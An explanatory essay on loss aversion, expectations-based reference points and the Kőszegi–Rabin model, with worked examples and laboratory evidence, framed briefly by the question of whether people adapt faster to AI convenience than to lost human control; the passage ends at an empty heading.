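# Expectations as reference points, and why people may adapt faster to gains than to losses

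## Gains, losses and the point they are measured from

A reference point is the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. The same salary, or the same say over one's own affairs, can please or disappoint depending on that level. The level also moves, which is roughly what people mean by getting used to something.

Artificial intelligence tends to save people trouble while leaving them fewer decisions to make. An assistant that books journeys, drafts letters and picks suppliers makes its user's life easier, but the user may also lose some human control, meaning people's ability to make, check and reverse decisions that an AI system could otherwise make for them. Which do people stop noticing first, the gain in ease or the loss of control? Psychologists and economists have spent decades studying the more general question of how people adapt to gains and losses, mostly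 with sums of money, and nearly all of them start from the same theory.

### The value function

In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) tied satisfaction to changes from a reference point, whereas older economic theory ties it to totals, such as how much a person owns or consumes. They proposed a curve, the value function, that is zero at the reference point, rises for gains and falls more steeply for losses. The curve flattens as gains or losses get larger.

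The numbers that most people attach to this curve come from a later and rather small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure sums of money in three one-hour sessions, and fitted a curve to each student's choices. With the median values, the curve is:

- for a gain of x dollars, v = x^0.88
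- for a loss of x dollars, v = −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose a woman's reference point is the money she has now. Finding $100 is worth 100^0.88, or about 58 units, to her, and losing $100 is worth about −129. (The units are useful only for comparison.) The loss weighs 2.25 times as much as the equal gain, and this ratio is her loss aversion, which economists write as λ. A person with a λ above 1 is loss-averse, and a person with a λ below 1 is gain-seeking.

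The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change counts for less the further it is from the reference point. If she finds a second $100 on the same day, it adds about 48 units, compared with 58 for the first. Losing a second $100 subtracts about 109 units, compared with 129 for the first.

The same payment can be a gain or a loss, depending on the reference point. If she was counting on $200 and receives $100, the payment is worth 58 units measured from zero, but −129 measured from $200, because it falls $100 short. Changing λ can make a loss larger or smaller, but only a shift in the reference point can turn a gain into a loss. The combined value of repeated losses also depends on whether the reference point moves between them. If she loses $100 twice and her reference point stays where it began, the two losses together come to 238 units. If it drops to her new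 level after the first loss, the second also falls on the steep part of the curve, and the total is 259.

Loss aversion also shows up in the students' choices without any curve-fitting. Tversky and Kahneman asked them how large a prize they would need before accepting an even chance of losing $100, and the median answer was $202. The median was $61 for a possible loss of $25 and $280 for a loss of $150. The students wanted about twice the possible loss, a little more for the smallest stake and a little less for the largest. They were paid a flat fee, so none of them stood to lose real money, but Tversky and Kahneman reported that in their experience this made little difference.

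### How general loss aversion is

A sample of twenty-five students is weak evidence for a constant of human nature, and later averages are lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports even lower averages from two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 17 studies of financial lotteries and gave 1.31. The other covered 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model.

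Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Looming Large or Seeming Small* that researchers have overlooked how many people give more weight to gains than to losses. They ran three surveys representative of the United States, with 3,000 respondents in total and real money at stake. They found that around half the population is "loss tolerant", meaning they will take a bet that includes a loss even when it loses money on average. Earlier work, mostly with students and laboratory volunteers, had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90 percent. The loss-tolerant respondents were also more likely to report recent gambling and to keep more of their assets in shares, which suggests that the surveys measured a real trait and not just confusion about the questions.

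Loss aversion is still a common trait, but the claim that "losses hurt twice as much" is not enough to predict how a whole public will feel about losing something.

### Where the reference point comes from

The arithmetic above took the reference point as given. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that the status quo, social norms or a person's aspirations might set it, but they did not specify how it changes over time, as Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007) point out in *Reference Point Adaptation*. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, still called research on the nature of reference points "quite limited".

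This gap is serious because a theorist who can put the reference point wherever the data require can explain almost any choice after the fact, and the explanation may succeed only because of that freedom. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009) raise this worry in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, which opens with a case that helps compare the main candidates for the reference point. Two identical workers each get a 5 percent raise, but one had expected 10 percent and the other had expected no raise. If both earned $50,000 before, both now earn $52,500.

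The simplest candidate for the reference point is the status quo, meaning the situation just before the change. Both workers then start from $50,000 and gain $2,500, so they should feel the same. Economists have often assumed that people use the status quo, and this describes many laboratory experiments reasonably well, but it fits ordinary trade badly. A bicycle shop owner presumably does not feel each sale as the loss of a bicycle, an objection that appears in *Reference dependence*, a set of notes on behavioural economics on the Jason Collins blog.

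A second possible reference point is past consumption, or what people have lately been living on. Both workers feel a gain at first, but it fades because after a year they are used to living on $52,500. Lottery winners are the familiar example, since the week after the draw presumably feels quite different from the year after it. This reference point implies adaptation, but it doesn't explain why the two workers would feel differently from each other if they have been living alike.

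People may also measure gains and losses from a goal. If both workers had aimed to reach $54,000 this year, both are $1,500 short and have something to regret. Heath et al. (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that people show loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around goals. In one of their problems, two women who normally do 25 sit-ups both stop, exhausted, at 35. Sally had aimed for 31 and Trish for 39, so the same result should please Sally and disappoint Trish. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* adds field evidence that runners' satisfaction follows the value function on both sides of their target time. Falling short of the target mattered more than beating it, and each further departure from it mattered less. Satisfaction also jumped at the target, a feature the original value function lacks.

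The remaining candidate is the salary each worker expected. The first worker expected $55,000 and so loses $2,500, while her colleague expected $50,000 and gains $2,500. Of the four candidates, only expectations make the two workers differ without further assumptions about how they live or what they aim for. Abeler and colleagues think the first worker "probably feels less satisfied", and most readers will agree, though at this stage that is an intuition rather than a finding.

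In everyday life, the candidate reference points are hard to tell apart. Someone whose circumstances are stable expects them to continue, so her expectations match her status quo. What she consumed last year shapes what she expects this year, and her goals and expectations influence each other. Kőszegi and Rabin, who built a formal model with expectations as the reference point, argue that the older experiments have the same problem. In virtually all of the studies that economists had read as support for the status quo, participants could plausibly expect to keep what they had, so the results fit either view. To separate the two, a researcher needs people with the same status quo but different expectations, like the two workers.

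### Strength of feeling and speed of adaptation

Reference-point adaptation is the movement of the reference point towards an outcome that has occurred. Once the reference point reaches that outcome, people no longer experience it as a gain or a loss. The value function does not determine how quickly the reference point moves, or whether it moves at the same speed after gains and losses. In asymmetric adaptation, the reference point moves further or faster after a gain than after an equal loss. Arkes and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with share prices.

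Asymmetric adaptation is different from loss aversion, though the two are easy to confuse because both make losses matter more than gains. Loss aversion concerns how strongly a person feels a loss from a given reference point, while asymmetric adaptation concerns how long the feeling lasts. A person can show either one without the other. The three invented people below each experience a gain and an equal loss. The figures give the strength of the feeling that remains, and leave out diminishing sensitivity to keep the arithmetic simple.

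| Person | Share of the remaining gap that closes each month | At once (gain / loss) | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, λ = 2 | Half after a gain, half after a loss | 100 / 200 | 50 / 100 | 25 / 50 |
| Neutral, λ = 1 | Half after a gain, a fifth after a loss | 100 / 100 | 50 / 80 | 25 / 64 |
| Gain-seeking, λ = 0.8 | Half after a gain, a fifth after a loss | 100 / 80 | 50 / 64 | 25 / 51 |

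The loss-averse person feels the loss twice as strongly as the gain on every date, and both feelings fade at the same rate. The neutral person feels both equally on the first day, but two months later she feels the loss about 2.6 times as strongly. A researcher who interviewed her only then, and assumed her reference point had not moved, would estimate her λ at about 2.6, when it is actually 1. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would need to measure her feelings both soon after the change and later, or find her reference point independently.

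The gain-seeking person matters because Chapman and colleagues found so many people like her. At first she minds the loss less than she enjoys the gain, but within a month this reverses because her reference point is slow to come down after a loss. So a public with little loss aversion could still end up more troubled by its losses than pleased by its gains.

Suppose the gain is convenience from AI and the loss is a loss of human control, though control may behave differently from the money and consumer goods that most of the estimates of λ above come from. Suppose also that people stop noticing a change once the feeling drops below a fixed level, say 25 units. The loss-averse person stops noticing the convenience after two months and the lost control after three. The neutral person also stops noticing the convenience after two months, but she notices the loss for more than six. Under both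 asymmetries, then, convenience fades from notice first, which answers the opening question, and slow adaptation to losses can lengthen the interval much more than loss aversion does. Both also count against the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that the public will lose control without complaint, because a person who adapts slowly to a loss has longer to object to it.

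## How the Kőszegi–Rabin model turns expectations into a reference point

The table above assigned reference points to the three invented people. Kőszegi and Rabin wanted to give the theorist less freedom to choose the reference point. In their 2006 model, a person's reference point is what she recently believed would happen, and her beliefs must match how she will actually behave. The model has become the standard account of expectations-based reference points. Even *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), which proposes a rival, calls it the most prominent framework that explains where the reference point comes from.

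### Consumption utility and gain-loss utility

In the model, the utility of an outcome has two parts:

- u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r)

Here c is what the person gets and r is her reference point. The first part, m, is consumption utility, the value an outcome has regardless of what she expected. The second, n, is gain-loss utility, the extra pleasure or pain of getting more or less than the reference point. The value function of prospect theory covers only gain-loss utility. Kőszegi and Rabin restored consumption utility because people also care about what they can do with the things they get. For example, if someone's reference point is a quart less water than she needs to survive, gaining a quart would please her far more than losing another would upset her, which is the reverse of loss aversion.

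Gain-loss utility depends on how much consumption utility is at stake, so losing a $10 bill hurts more than losing a paper clip. In the simplest version, which ignores diminishing sensitivity:

- a gain of x units of consumption utility adds η × x
- a loss of x units subtracts η × λ × x

The new symbol, η (eta), is the gain weight, which measures how much a person cares about gains relative to consumption itself. The examples below use a gain weight of 1 and a λ of 2, and count each dollar as one unit of consumption utility. An unexpected gain of $100 then adds 200 units of utility, half from the money and half from the surprise. An unexpected loss of $100 reduces utility by 300 units. Judged by these totals alone, loss aversion would appear to be 1.5, although λ is 2. The λ in this model therefore differs slightly from the λ that experimenters usually report. With a gain weight of 1, it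 would have to be 3 for losses to have the familiar two-to-one effect relative to gains.

People compute gains and losses separately for each dimension of consumption. A woman who buys shoes on impulse gains shoes and loses money, and she feels the loss more even if the shoes are worth exactly what she paid. If she netted the two first, she would feel neither a gain nor a loss.

### A reference point made of probabilities

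People are often unsure what will happen, so the reference point in the model is a whole probability distribution. The person compares each outcome she might get with each outcome she thought possible, and weights every comparison by its probability. If F(c) is the probability of getting c and G(r) is the probability she had given to r, her utility is:

- U(F | G) = the sum, over every c and r, of F(c) × G(r) × u(c | r)

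Suppose a man expected either $0 or $100, with equal chances, and receives $50. This is a gain of $50 compared with $0 and a loss of $50 compared with $100. Losses count twice as much as gains, so his gain-loss utility is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × (2 × 50) = −25. The money itself is worth 50, so his total utility is 25. If he had expected exactly $50, there would have been no gain or loss and his total would have been 50. He expected $50 on average in both cases, but in the first he was mildly disappointed because he might have received $100.

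There is some evidence for such mixed feelings. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported both positive and negative emotions. It is less certain that the disappointment outweighs the relief, as loss aversion implies here. In 2006, Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no evidence either way.

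In the model, a person's reference point comes from the beliefs she held between first thinking about the matter and shortly before the outcome. If she learns five minutes beforehand that $100 she has long expected is not coming, she changes her beliefs at once, but she still feels the missing money as a loss when the five minutes are up. The model also covers things that nobody owns in advance. A woman who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than one who never planned to go.

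### Plans that sustain themselves

A person's expectations depend partly on what she intends to do, but they also affect what she wants to do. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this circularity by requiring her expectations to match what she will want to do. A plan is a personal equilibrium if a person who expects to follow it will want to follow it. It need not be a good plan. In *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University, Sarver (2024) explains this requirement as a constraint that rules out plans she could not carry through.

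The main example in the 2006 paper is a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her and she knows they cost $80.

If she expects to buy the shoes, buying gives her 60 − 80 = −20, with no gain or loss relative to her expectations. If she walks out instead, she keeps $80 she had expected to spend, a gain of 80, but she loses the shoes she had expected to own, a loss of 2 × 60 = 120. Walking out gives her 80 − 120 = −40, so she buys.

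If she expects not to buy, walking past gives her zero. Buying still gives −20 in consumption utility, plus 60 for the unexpected shoes and minus 160 for the unexpected spending. The total is −120, so she walks past.

At any price from $40 to $90, she will follow through on either plan, buying if she expected to buy and not buying if she expected not to. Below $40 she buys regardless of what she expected, and above $90 she never buys. For shoes worth v, the two limits are v(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) and v(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), so the range widens as loss aversion (λ) grows and shrinks to the single price v when λ is 1.

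A preferred personal equilibrium is the plan with the highest expected utility among those she would carry through. At $80, that plan is not to buy, which gives her 0 instead of −20. When she knows the price, her preferred plan is to buy if it is below $60 and not to buy if it is above, just as if she felt no gains or losses. Without uncertainty, loss aversion therefore makes no difference to her choices, provided that she settles on the best plan. If she has come to expect to follow the worse one, she may carry it out anyway to avoid the sense of loss from changing it.

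Uncertainty gives expectations more influence. Suppose the shoes turn up at a price she thought very unlikely. The most she will pay depends on what she had expected:

| What she expected | Most she will pay |
|---|---|
| Not to buy | $40 |
| An even chance of free shoes, otherwise none | $50 |
| Free shoes for certain | $60 |
| To buy for $30 | $70 |

The first three rows show what Kőszegi and Rabin call the attachment effect. The more confidently she expected to have the shoes, the more it hurts to go without them, and the more she will pay. The last two rows show a comparison effect, in which a lower expected price makes any higher price feel like a bigger loss. Car dealers who quote a very low price and raise it later exploit the attachment effect, but they risk making the higher price feel like a bigger loss.

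The limits of $40 and $90 also describe the endowment effect, the tendency of people to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. A person who doesn't expect to get the shoes will pay up to $40. An owner who expects to keep them won't sell for less than $90, which is her willingness to accept. But the bicycle shop owner who looked odd under the status quo view expects to sell his stock, so he doesn't feel a sale as a loss. He feels a loss when a sale fails, because he had counted on the money.

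### Surprise risks and anticipated risks

In the 2007 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin asked why people gamble to avoid losses in the laboratory yet buy expensive insurance outside it. They argued that the laboratory gambles come as a surprise, while people usually expect the risks they insure against.

Kőszegi and Rabin consider a woman who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she had expected to pay nothing, buying the insurance lowers her utility by 165, with 55 from the money spent and 110 from the sense of loss. Taking the risk lowers it by 150 on average, so she doesn't insure, and diminishing sensitivity would make her even more inclined to take the risk. If she had planned to buy the insurance, the premium lowers her utility by only 55, because she expected to spend that money. Going without insurance would leave her either $55 better off or $45 worse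 off than planned. Adding the average payment, the sense of gain and the sense of loss gives −50 + 27.5 − 45 = −67.5, which is worse than −55, so she insures. Earlier psychologists had suggested that people do not feel planned spending as a loss, and the model formalizes that idea.

Personal equilibrium suits choices that people foresee but make only just before the outcome, such as whether to insure skis on a short rental. By then their expectations are set, and the choice cannot change them. When people choose long before the outcome, they have time to get used to their choice. For these cases, Kőszegi and Rabin define a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium as the option with the highest expected utility when each option is judged against the expectations it would create.

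The timing of her decision can change what she chooses. Suppose the insurance costs $70. If she expects to run the risk, her expected utility is −75, made up of −50 from money and −25 from gain-loss utility. If she can sign up well in advance, she insures, because that gives her −70. If she has to decide at the last minute, she would not follow through on a plan to insure. Dropping the insurance would leave her either $70 better off or $30 worse off than planned, for an expected utility of −45, which is better than the −70 from keeping it. Because she can foresee this, she cannot expect to insure, so she runs the risk and ends up with −75.

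| Situation | Concept | Insurance at $55 | Insurance at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is a surprise and she expected to pay nothing | None needed, as her expectations are fixed | Takes the risk | Takes the risk |
| She foresees the choice but makes it late | Personal equilibrium | Either plan sustains itself | Only taking the risk sustains itself |
| The same, and she picks the best plan she will keep | Preferred personal equilibrium | Insures | Takes the risk |
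| She commits long before the outcome | Choice-acclimating personal equilibrium | Insures | Insures |

Kőszegi and Rabin also work out a case with diminishing sensitivity, using values they chose for illustration. A person with about $1 million faces an even chance of gaining or losing $100. She would pay about $9 to avoid the gamble if it came as a surprise, $48 if she had foreseen it, and $71 if she could commit in advance to avoiding it. When the stakes rise to $500,000, all three amounts are between $132,000 and $139,000, because consumption utility outweighs gain-loss utility.

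Real insurance customers behave somewhat like the woman who plans ahead. The economist Justin Sydnor found that most homeowners in his data paid about $100 extra a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. Only about one in twenty makes a claim in a given year, so the lower deductible saves them at most $25 a year on average. Typical versions of prospect theory predict that they would keep the $100 and accept the higher deductible. Overestimating the chance of a claim could also explain their choice.

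In the choice-acclimating version, Sarver shows, a person with a gain weight of 1 and a λ above 2 will also turn down a small free chance of winning money. At a λ of 2.25, a 1 percent chance of $100 is worth about −$0.24 to her, because hoping to win makes the likely outcome of winning nothing more painful. Kőszegi and Rabin find this less absurd than it sounds, and mention the suggestion that a slim chance of release may make prison harder to bear. They also doubt that people foresee how much a new hope will hurt. If people don't foresee it, many would accept the free chance.

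The idea of measuring outcomes against expectations is older than this model. David Bell in 1985, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1986 and Faruk Gul in 1991 built theories of disappointment. According to *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025), a person in Gul's theory judges the result of a risky action against the value the action had for her beforehand. These theories reduce the expected gamble to a single value and assume that the reference point forms after the choice, so they cannot distinguish surprise risks from anticipated ones. In 2000 Jonathan Shalev applied a similar idea to games, giving each player a reference point equal to the utility the player expects.

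### When news hurts more than the event

In the 2006 and 2007 models, a person feels gains and losses only at the moment of consumption. If she hears a year ahead that she will lose something, she feels no gain-loss pain at the news, and none when the loss comes, because by then she expects it. That is hard to believe. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, changed the model so that a change in beliefs about the future is itself pleasant or painful. A person's utility in each period is now:

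- the consumption utility of that period, plus
- gain-loss utility from comparing what she consumes now with what she expected to consume now, plus
- for each later period, γ × the gain-loss utility from comparing her new beliefs about that period with her old ones

The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a person feels news about later consumption. The earlier models in effect set it to zero. Kőszegi and Rabin think it most plausibly rises as that consumption gets closer, but they add that researchers have hardly tested this.

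Kőszegi and Rabin also changed how the model compares a person's old and new beliefs. It matches the worst outcomes she now expects with the worst she used to expect, the next worst with the next worst, and so on up to the best. Someone who had an even chance of spending 0 or 100 minutes with Johnny Depp, and now has an even chance of 20 or 120, feels a gain of 20 minutes. If her beliefs stay the same, she feels no gain or loss. Comparing every old outcome with every new one would give her a sense of loss even then.

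Suppose a man learns in January that he will have $100 less to spend in June, and that his γ over those five months is 0.5. In January he feels a loss of 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 100. In June he loses 100 units of consumption utility, but his gain-loss utility is zero because June turns out as he expected. Without the warning, he would have felt nothing in January and lost 300 units in June, 200 of them from the shock.

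So a fully expected loss brings no gain-loss pain when it arrives, because the pain came with the news. A researcher who interviewed this man only in June would find no sense of loss and might conclude that he did not mind, even though he minded in January and is still $100 poorer. Researchers could make the same mistake about any loss that people have long seen coming, including a loss of human control to AI.

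He avoids all the pain in June only if the January news makes the loss certain. Less definite news reduces that pain but does not remove it. If the news only raises the chance of the loss from zero to one half, he feels 50 in January. If the loss then happens, he feels another 100 in June, because half of it still comes as a surprise.

News that arrives in pieces is worse on average than the same news all at once. Take someone with an even chance of $0 or $100 and a γ of 1. If she learns the result all at once, her gain-loss utility averages −25. If she first gets a hint that is right three times out of four and then learns the result, the average is −31.25, because when her hopes rise and then collapse, the loss hurts more than the earlier gain pleased her. Kőszegi and Rabin see indirect support in experiments where people bet less on a lottery if they had to watch the results round by round.

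In the 2009 model, people also react differently to small windfalls and small losses. If γ is below 1, spending more today gives more pleasure than the prospect of spending more later, and cutting spending today hurts more than the prospect of cutting it later. A person therefore spends a small windfall at once but puts off cutting her spending after a small loss. Her reference point has already moved to her new plan by the time she makes the cut, but an observer could mistake the delay for slow adaptation to losses.

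### Rational expectations

The model assumes that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own reactions to them. This is a strong assumption to make about a shopper, and even stronger for someone facing a change that nobody has lived through before. Kőszegi and Rabin defend it as a "disciplined and largely realistic first pass", and point out that anyone can combine the model's utility function with a different theory of beliefs.

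Discipline is the stronger part of the defence, as research on taxi drivers shows. Some drivers seem to stop work once they reach a target income for the day. The economist Henry Farber found that such targets fit his data best when they varied between drivers and from day to day, and he concluded that this variation made the idea less useful. If the target is what a driver expected to earn that day, a researcher can work it out from ordinary earnings instead of fitting it afterwards. Drivers should then be more likely to go home early after a good morning only if they didn't expect it. This advantage would disappear if the theorist could choose the driver's beliefs freely.

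Kőszegi and Rabin concede that people underestimate how quickly their reference point will adjust, a mistake the model leaves out. As a result, people put too much weight on gains and losses when they choose. Someone might sacrifice a lot to avoid a loss that she would soon have stopped feeling. For this reason, Kőszegi and Rabin trust the model more to predict what people do than to measure how well off they are.

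The model also does not guarantee that a self-sustaining plan exists unless the person can choose any probabilistic mixture of her options. *On the existence of personal equilibria* (2025) revisits this question. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* avoids the circularity between plans and expectations by deriving the reference point from the person's preferences.

### The freedom that remains

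The model does not specify how recent a "recent" expectation has to be. If the shopper had been thinking about the shoes for weeks, the prices she imagined during that time belong in her reference point, but if she first thought of buying when she saw them in the window, only the price on the tag does. The prediction for the same purchase can therefore depend on when she started thinking about it, which an economist rarely knows. The choice between the late and early versions of equilibrium raises the same problem, because the theory does not specify how long a person takes to get used to her own decision.

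Kőszegi and Rabin call this a weakness, but they argue that in many situations common sense makes the right version clear, as it does for ski rental. They add that the versions predict different choices, so a person's behaviour can reveal which one applies. But a researcher who uses a set of choices to pick the version cannot use the same choices to test it. She would have to fix the time lag in advance, or estimate it in one setting and apply it in another.

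Even clean data on choices may not show whether people have a reference point. Sarver presents a 2016 result by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Collin Raymond about people who commit early to gambles over money. If λ is between 1 and 2 and the gain weight is 1, all their choices also fit rank-dependent utility, an older theory with no reference point. In that theory, people weight each outcome by more or less than its true probability, depending on how it ranks among the others. This is one more reason to compare people who differ only in their expectations, like the two workers with the same raise.

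The theorist also has to decide which things a person experiences as separate dimensions. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a woman who expected six ounces of one brand of orange juice and is offered eight ounces of another that she can barely tell apart from it. She may refuse the swap if each brand is its own dimension, because she then loses one juice and gains the other, but she accepts if both count simply as juice. They recommend using the dimensions that people experience as distinct, which is sensible but leaves room for judgement.

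Another limit of their model, more important for the study of adaptation, is that the 2009 version moves the reference point all the way to a person's new beliefs by the next period. Kőszegi and Rabin note that this rules out gradual adjustment. The adjustment rate, meaning the share of the gap between outcome and reference point that closes in one period, is 1 for any outcome the person now fully expects, whether it is a gain or a loss. The assumption fails when periods become very short. If news arrives in many small pieces and each counts in full, the total pain grows without limit, which they accept is unrealistic. They suggest using a weighted average of past beliefs as the reference point instead. This would make adjustment gradual, but equally so after gains and losses if the weights were the same for good and bad news. The model therefore includes loss aversion but not asymmetric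 adaptation, and adding asymmetric adaptation would require separate evidence.

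## Whether experiments support expectations as the reference point

Researchers need evidence that people have an expectations-based reference point before they can measure how fast it moves. In a laboratory, they can compare people who own the same things but expect different outcomes, which is rarely possible in everyday life. Economists have mostly used two kinds of task. In effort tasks, people do dull work, and the researcher varies a payment that doesn't depend on how much they do. In exchange tasks, people receive an object, and the researcher varies the chance that they will be allowed or forced to trade it.

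### Effort tasks

Abeler and colleagues ran the experiment that later effort tasks follow, with 180 students at the University of Bonn, and published the final version in 2011. Each student sat alone in a room and counted the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros. Each correct count earned 20 cents, and the student could stop at any point within an hour. Before starting, the student picked one of two sealed envelopes. One held a card reading "Acquired earnings", and the other held a card with a fixed sum, €3 for one group of 60 students and €7 for another. The student opened the envelope only after stopping work and was paid according to the card.

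Standard economic theory predicts that the fixed sum won't affect how long people work, because counting more tables changes neither the sum nor the chance of getting it. A status quo reference point implies the same, since both groups were in the same position when they arrived.

If expectations are the reference point, the prediction is different. Suppose a student has earned €5 so far. If the fixed sum is €7, her expectations include a 50% chance of €7, so collecting only her earnings would feel like a loss of €2, and she can shrink that loss by working longer. If the fixed sum is €3, working longer increases the loss she will feel if her envelope holds the €3. Without gain-loss utility, another table would be worth 10 cents to her, since she has an even chance of collecting the 20 cents it pays. With a gain weight of 1 and a λ of 2, it is worth 15 cents while her earnings are below the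 fixed sum and 5 cents once they have passed it. Students should therefore work longer when the fixed sum is larger, and an unusually large number should stop exactly when their earnings match it.

The results matched both predictions. Students with the €3 card stopped at €7.37 on average, after about 32 minutes, and students with the €7 card stopped at €9.22, after about 38 minutes. The most common stopping point in each group was the fixed sum. In the €3 group, 15 percent stopped at exactly €3 and 3.3 percent at €7, while in the €7 group, 1.7 percent stopped at €3 and 16.7 percent at €7.

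Abeler and colleagues also tested whether the students stopped at these amounts only because they had just read about them. They gave another 60 students envelopes that contained either their earnings or their earnings plus €3, and halved the rate per table. The phrase "3 euros" appeared just as often in the instructions, but working more or less could no longer change the size of a possible loss. Only 3.3 percent of these students stopped at €3, although 65 percent worked long enough to reach it.

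The clustering is more persuasive than the averages because a wish to work harder for a more generous experimenter might raise the average but wouldn't make people stop at exactly €7. The clusters are small, though, with nine students at €3 in one group and ten at €7 in the other. Abeler and colleagues also concede that a theory without reference points might produce some of these results if the burden of work depended on how much money a person received. They saw no natural way to build such a theory, however.

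### Exchange tasks

Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people an item and randomly varied the probability that they would be allowed to trade it. Someone with little chance of trading expects to go home with the item, so giving it up would feel like a loss, while someone with a good chance can plan on having the alternative. Everyone owns the item at the start, so a status quo reference point can't explain a difference between the groups. People who were less likely to be able to trade chose to keep their item more often, as the model predicts. A second experiment, on how much people value an item, also led Ericson and Fuster to conclude that expectations set the reference point "at least in part".

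Other experiments with similar designs have found less support for expectations as the reference point. Giving someone a mug changes more than her expectations, because she also holds it and knows that somebody has assigned it to her. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) tried to remove these other influences by treating a mug and a pen identically except for the probability that a person would end up owning each one. If expectations cause the endowment effect, people should have preferred the item they were more likely to get. Heffetz and List found no evidence that expectations alone produced any of the effect.

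Their article *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014) separates assignment from expectations more directly. A course outline, *heffetz and list 2014 on reference* (2015), describes how a coin flip assigned each person a mug or a pen. Some people then learned that there was a 99 percent chance they would have to keep the item, so they had good reason to expect to leave with it. Across three experiments, mere assignment could affect people's choices, but Heffetz and List found no large role for expectations. This result challenges a model that List's own earlier work had helped to inspire. He had found that the endowment effect fades as people gain trading experience, which fits the model if experienced traders, like the bicycle shop owner, expect to sell.

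Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019), in *Randomizing Endowments*, varied the chance that people would be forced to exchange their object. If expectations set the reference point, a loss-averse person who can't count on keeping her object should be more willing to trade it. The test was large for the field, with 930 participants, but it produced only tentative support, and small changes in the design altered the results.

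### Choices between gambles

In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) asked people to choose between gambles with prizes of up to a week's salary, and estimated which of six rules for setting the reference point best fitted each person's choices.

Two rules accounted for more than 60 percent of the participants. One was the status quo, which in this experiment meant the guaranteed participation fee. The other was the security level, the largest amount a person can be sure of getting. Suppose she can choose between a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal chance and one that pays 75 a quarter of the time and 25 otherwise. The worst outcomes are 0 and 25, so she can guarantee herself 25 by choosing the second gamble, and she counts anything above 25 as a gain. In earlier studies of medical decisions, people reasoned aloud in a similar way when comparing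 a guaranteed number of years of life with a riskier treatment.

At most 20 percent of the participants used a reference point based on expectations, either the average payoff of a gamble or the whole range of its outcomes. This is the most damaging result for the theory if taken at face value, but both rules assume that a person takes on a gamble's odds as her reference point as soon as she considers choosing it. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, that is true of choices people make well in advance, but not of gambles that come as a surprise. A participant who came in expecting only her fee would then measure every gamble against the fee, just as she would if she used the status quo. Some of the people Baillon and colleagues count as using the status quo may therefore have been using their earlier expectations. Earlier expectations can't explain the use of the security level, which depends on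 the options on offer and ignores how likely each outcome is.

### Why an average can hide the effect

The usual predictions in effort and exchange tasks also assume that everyone is loss-averse. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption explains much of the conflict between the results. They include *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, a 2017 paper by Uri Gneezy and three colleagues, among the limited or contradictory findings. Lorenz Goette is a co-author of the 2017 paper, of *Randomizing Endowments* and of the original effort experiment, so at least one of the people proposing the new explanation had obtained results on both sides.

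The surveys by Chapman and colleagues suggest that many people are gain-seeking rather than loss-averse. If the model is right, they should react to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people.

Suppose a woman holds one of two objects, each worth 10 units to her, and there is an even chance that she will be forced to swap whatever she says. If she asks to swap, she gets the other object for certain, so her utility is 10, with no gain or loss. If she asks to keep hers, she could end up with either, and half of the comparisons between what she gets and what she might have got involve gaining one object and losing the other. With a λ of 2, each of those comparisons is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the average over all comparisons is −5 and her total utility is only 5. She therefore asks to swap. With a λ of 0.5, each is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the average is 2.5 and her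 total is 12.5, and she asks to keep her object. Without the threat of a forced swap, she would be indifferent at either value of λ.

A similar reversal occurs in effort tasks. In Campos-Mercade and colleagues' version, each person had a 50 percent chance of being paid 20 cents per task. Otherwise, she received $20 or nothing, regardless of how many tasks she completed. In the low condition, she had a 5 percent chance of receiving $20 and a 45 percent chance of receiving nothing. In the high condition, these probabilities were reversed. The table shows the value of one more task for people with three different values of λ, assuming a gain weight of 1 and earnings between $0 and $20.

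| λ | Low condition | High condition | Predicted response to higher expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (loss-averse) | 6 cents | 14 cents | Works more |
| 1 (neutral) | 10 cents | 10 cents | No change |
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 12 cents | 8 cents | Works less |

In the high condition, a loss-averse person works to avoid falling far short of the $20 she might have had. A gain-seeking person cares more about the pleasure of getting $20, and each extra dollar she earns makes that gain smaller.

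If a sample contains both kinds of people, their reactions partly cancel out. An experimenter who looks only at the average may find a weak effect or none, even though expectations influenced nearly everybody. To detect the effect, the experimenter has to measure each person's λ first.

### Measuring λ first

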